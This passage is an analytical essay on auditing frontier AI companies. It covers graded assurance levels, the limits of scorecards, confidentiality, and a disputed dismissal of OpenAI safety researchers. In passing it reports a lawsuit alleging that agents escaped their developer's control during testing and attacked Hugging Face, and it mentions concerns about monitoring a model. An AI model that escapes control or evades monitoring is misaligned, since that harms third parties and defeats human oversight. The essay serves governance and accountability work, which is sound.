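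Six companies are forming safety teams in the same month, so a researcher who recorded their models' answers before the deadline could look for changes over the following year. The comparison will be poor, though, because the companies are acting together and at least some of them can meet the pledge by renaming an existing team. An auditor could tell a new team from a renamed one by asking who joined, what they did before, and whether they can delay anything.

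### Auditing the company as well as the model

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for such audits. They argue that testing a model in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion about a company, because risk also depends on computing hardware and on how people make decisions. A model may pass every test in the week of the audit even though nobody at the company has the authority to stop the next model. They want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, governance records and how the company divides its computing power. Seeing how OpenAI divided its computing power would have let auditors directly check Jan Leike's complaint that his team there struggled to get enough.

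The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly examines one system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and looks at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

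Tracing a refusal to a signed decision would probably take at least a second-level audit. The hypothetical auditor needed edit histories and launch approvals, and had to trust that the company had handed over all of them. If the company had deleted the old head's comment of 10 January, a second-level audit might not have found it.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit report to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions to lapse when a condition fails. Matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, would get periodic reviews, while new releases and serious incidents would trigger extra ones. Staff changes would fit well into this scheme. An auditor could write that a favourable finding assumes the company has at least six experienced testers and a head of safety who can delay a launch, and the company would have to report when it no longer had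 either. Operators of hazardous plants already assess reorganisations in a similar way.

Published scorecards are a much weaker substitute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, with governance and accountability as one of six categories. OpenAI was then the only one of the seven that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index asked in 2023 whether developers disclosed the instructions they gave the people who produced their data. These indexes put pressure on companies to publish more, but yearly grades don't show when a reorganisation happened, and a company can earn credit for a good written policy that its managers ignore.

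### Missing methods, trade secrets and box-ticking

Some critics doubt that anyone can carry out serious audits yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements of one proposed federal framework, including third-party audits, depend on methods that do not exist. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Both concerns are serious for judging whether a model is dangerous, but they apply less to the organisational half of an audit, because financial auditors routinely check who approved a document and whether that person had the authority.

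Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to that half. Reward weights and training data are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and a competitor would learn a lot from them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, but the summary would be hard to trust if the company's own model wrote it.

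Even a state government can struggle to get information from an AI lab. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. A company facing a lawsuit has reasons to disclose as little as possible.

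The complaint also claims that the attack was the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. A few dozen external messages can't establish that. Better evidence would be any internal warnings about the test environment, the replies to them, and the number of people assigned to monitor it in the weeks before July. Repeated warnings from staff to managers would make the state's explanation much more likely, but if nobody raised a concern, the cause may have been ignorance.

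Employees can legitimately want some records kept private. An auditor studying turnover needs to know what people worked on and when they left, but seldom needs to know about an illness or a divorce. Replacing names with job titles does little to protect identities in a small team, because everyone knows who the head of health policy was. Even averages can expose people. If four testers give their managers an average score of 3 out of 5 in an anonymous survey, and the average rises to 3.67 after one leaves and the others answer as before, the tester who left must have given a 1. Privacy is even harder to protect in disputed dismissals such as Ryan Beiermeister's, because the key record may be a colleague's confidential complaint.

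The last risk is that audits become routine paperwork. Brundage and colleagues warn of a "checkbox exercise", which is easy to fall into with company records, since a form can have every signature even if the approver spent two minutes on it. The number of warnings that changed a decision is harder to fake than the number of forms. An auditor who depends on a company's fees may also not want to displease it. The proposal therefore calls for a body to audit the auditors, waiting periods before people move between audit firms and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Waiting periods would be a burden in a field where the same few people move from lab to lab, but without them an auditor could be reviewing a future employer's decisions.

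### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

An auditor who interviews staff needs them to speak freely, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 may have made that harder. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager.

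| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | It found a pattern of misconduct by the three, with several clear violations of its policies on handling information |
| Wang | OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email; the company had given her access for recruiting, and IT had not acted on her request to remove it | The same; no details published |
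| Balesni | He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

The three also deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. Their letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

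The accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have given METR something that company procedure did not allow, especially if the procedure was unclear. But OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Forlini's questions, whereas Korbak says a manager told him that his was linked. Wang's case looks different from the other two because the reason she describes concerns an email account and has no obvious connection to METR. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not discussing former employees in public, but its silence makes the accusation impossible to check.

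An auditor could compare Korbak's messages to METR with the written rules of the engagement to see whether he broke those rules. The email system's access log and the date of Wang's request to IT would show whether she opened the account after she no longer needed it. The auditor should also find out when OpenAI opened its investigation, and whether other employees who handled information in the same way kept their jobs. If only the three who had pressed safety concerns lost theirs, OpenAI's explanation would be much less convincing.

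The dismissals could affect future audits regardless of who is right. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI might use their case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. Wang warned that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Employees could become more careful about what they tell evaluators even if they don't believe the researchers' whole account.

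Existing protections are a poor fit for staff who talk to an outside auditor. When current and former employees called for stronger whistleblower protection in 2024, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But a hotline takes reports inside the company, and an auditor's contact has to talk to someone outside it. SB 53 protects certain safety staff when they report a serious danger, if they report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with power over them or over the problem. The list doesn't include private evaluators, even those the company invited in.

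A contract could fill part of the gap before any new law does. It could state which records the company's staff may share and who settles doubtful cases. It could also require the company to tell the auditor promptly when it dismisses someone who has served as a contact, so that the auditor could interview that person before finishing the report.
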